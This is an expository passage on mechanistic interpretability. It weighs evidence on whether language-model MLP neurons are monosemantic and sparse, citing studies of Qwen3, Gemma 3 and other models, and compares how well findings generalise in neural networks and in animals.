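Evidence suggests that single neurons give an incomplete picture even in InceptionV1's early layers, where they had seemed clearest. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to these layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. These results don't prove superposition, because an SAE can also divide one real feature into several.

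### Extending the claim to language models

Extrapolating from a repaired image classifier to language models is the kind of inference Cammarata criticises, so the case depends on testing language models directly. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on the threshold for counting an activation and on what counts as one job, and reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

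Goodfire's more detailed study followed in November 2026, with Cammarata among its authors. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only selected groups of its MLP neurons, called experts, for each token. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts, the language-modelling loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were genuinely polysemantic. For strong activations, simulating a neuron from its written description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

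Its sparsity figures come from one model. In an independent test, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In each of the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But the number needed still rose:

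| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so even the largest model needed far more than the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's figure excludes an expert that is active for every token, which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model Goodfire studied keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If all active neurons are ranked together, that model needs 12%.

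These results limit the claim about sparsity, but they don't show that the neurons are hard to interpret. A prediction that depended on 286,000 neurons would be hard to explain even if each neuron had a clear role. inneratom-ai has not yet published a planned test of the 90% estimate.

Work from outside Goodfire supports part of Cammarata's position. Shone and Dunlap, in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated facts, one about a program for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

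In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) also expects little superposition in MLP neurons, partly because the interference would be too noisy. Linsefors does expect superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. If that is right, the old conclusion could be wrong about neurons but correct about the vectors that pass between layers, so evidence about one kind of component would not settle the question for the whole network.

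Several researchers are unconvinced that the essay changes much. According to the news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. These are judgements about the field, not tests of the neurons. Cammarata has said that some readers took the claims too far.

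testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem closer to extrapolation. One of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which text researchers use to decide what a neuron does. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models with non-public architectures. The most informative next test would be to describe neurons using one collection of text and predict their effects on a very different one, in several families of models. That would show whether the new picture generalises better than the one it is meant to replace.

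### Differences that affect generalisation

The comparison with biology is unreliable mainly because animals come to resemble each other for different reasons than networks do. In other respects, networks are much easier to study than animals.

| What differs | Animals | Neural networks | Effect on generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of similarity | Common descent, sometimes convergence | Shared data and training objectives, sometimes inherited weights | Harder |
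| Position of parts | Largely fixed by a shared body plan | Order of heads and neurons within a layer is arbitrary | Harder |
| Access | Recordings cover a small part of the activity | All weights and activations, if the model is open | Easier |
| Repetition | No two trials are quite the same | Researchers can rerun the same computation | Easier |
| Intervention | Slow, costly and often permanent | Cheap and reversible | Easier |

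Mammals inherit many traits together from a common ancestor, so a newly discovered mammal will almost certainly have kidneys, and a biologist knows roughly where to look for them. Shared training data gives some reason to expect two separately trained models to learn similar things, but not to put them in the same place or compute them in the same way. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are an exception, because they are more like siblings than separate species.

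Exact repetition removes most measurement noise, but it does not add specimens, so a thousand runs of GPT-2 small can give precise results only about that model. Interventions that take little compute help more, because researchers can use them to test the target model directly with little prior knowledge of it, which largely avoids Steel's circle. But they also make it easy to try thousands of ablations and report only the few that look meaningful, which is the error behind the dead salmon result.

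Unlike biologists, interpretability researchers can also rerun a network's whole developmental history. They can train the same architecture from new random weights, or change only the data or only the objective, and see which mechanisms return. This is affordable for models the size of Pythia-160M. The largest models cost too much to retrain, and outsiders usually have neither their weights nor their training data.
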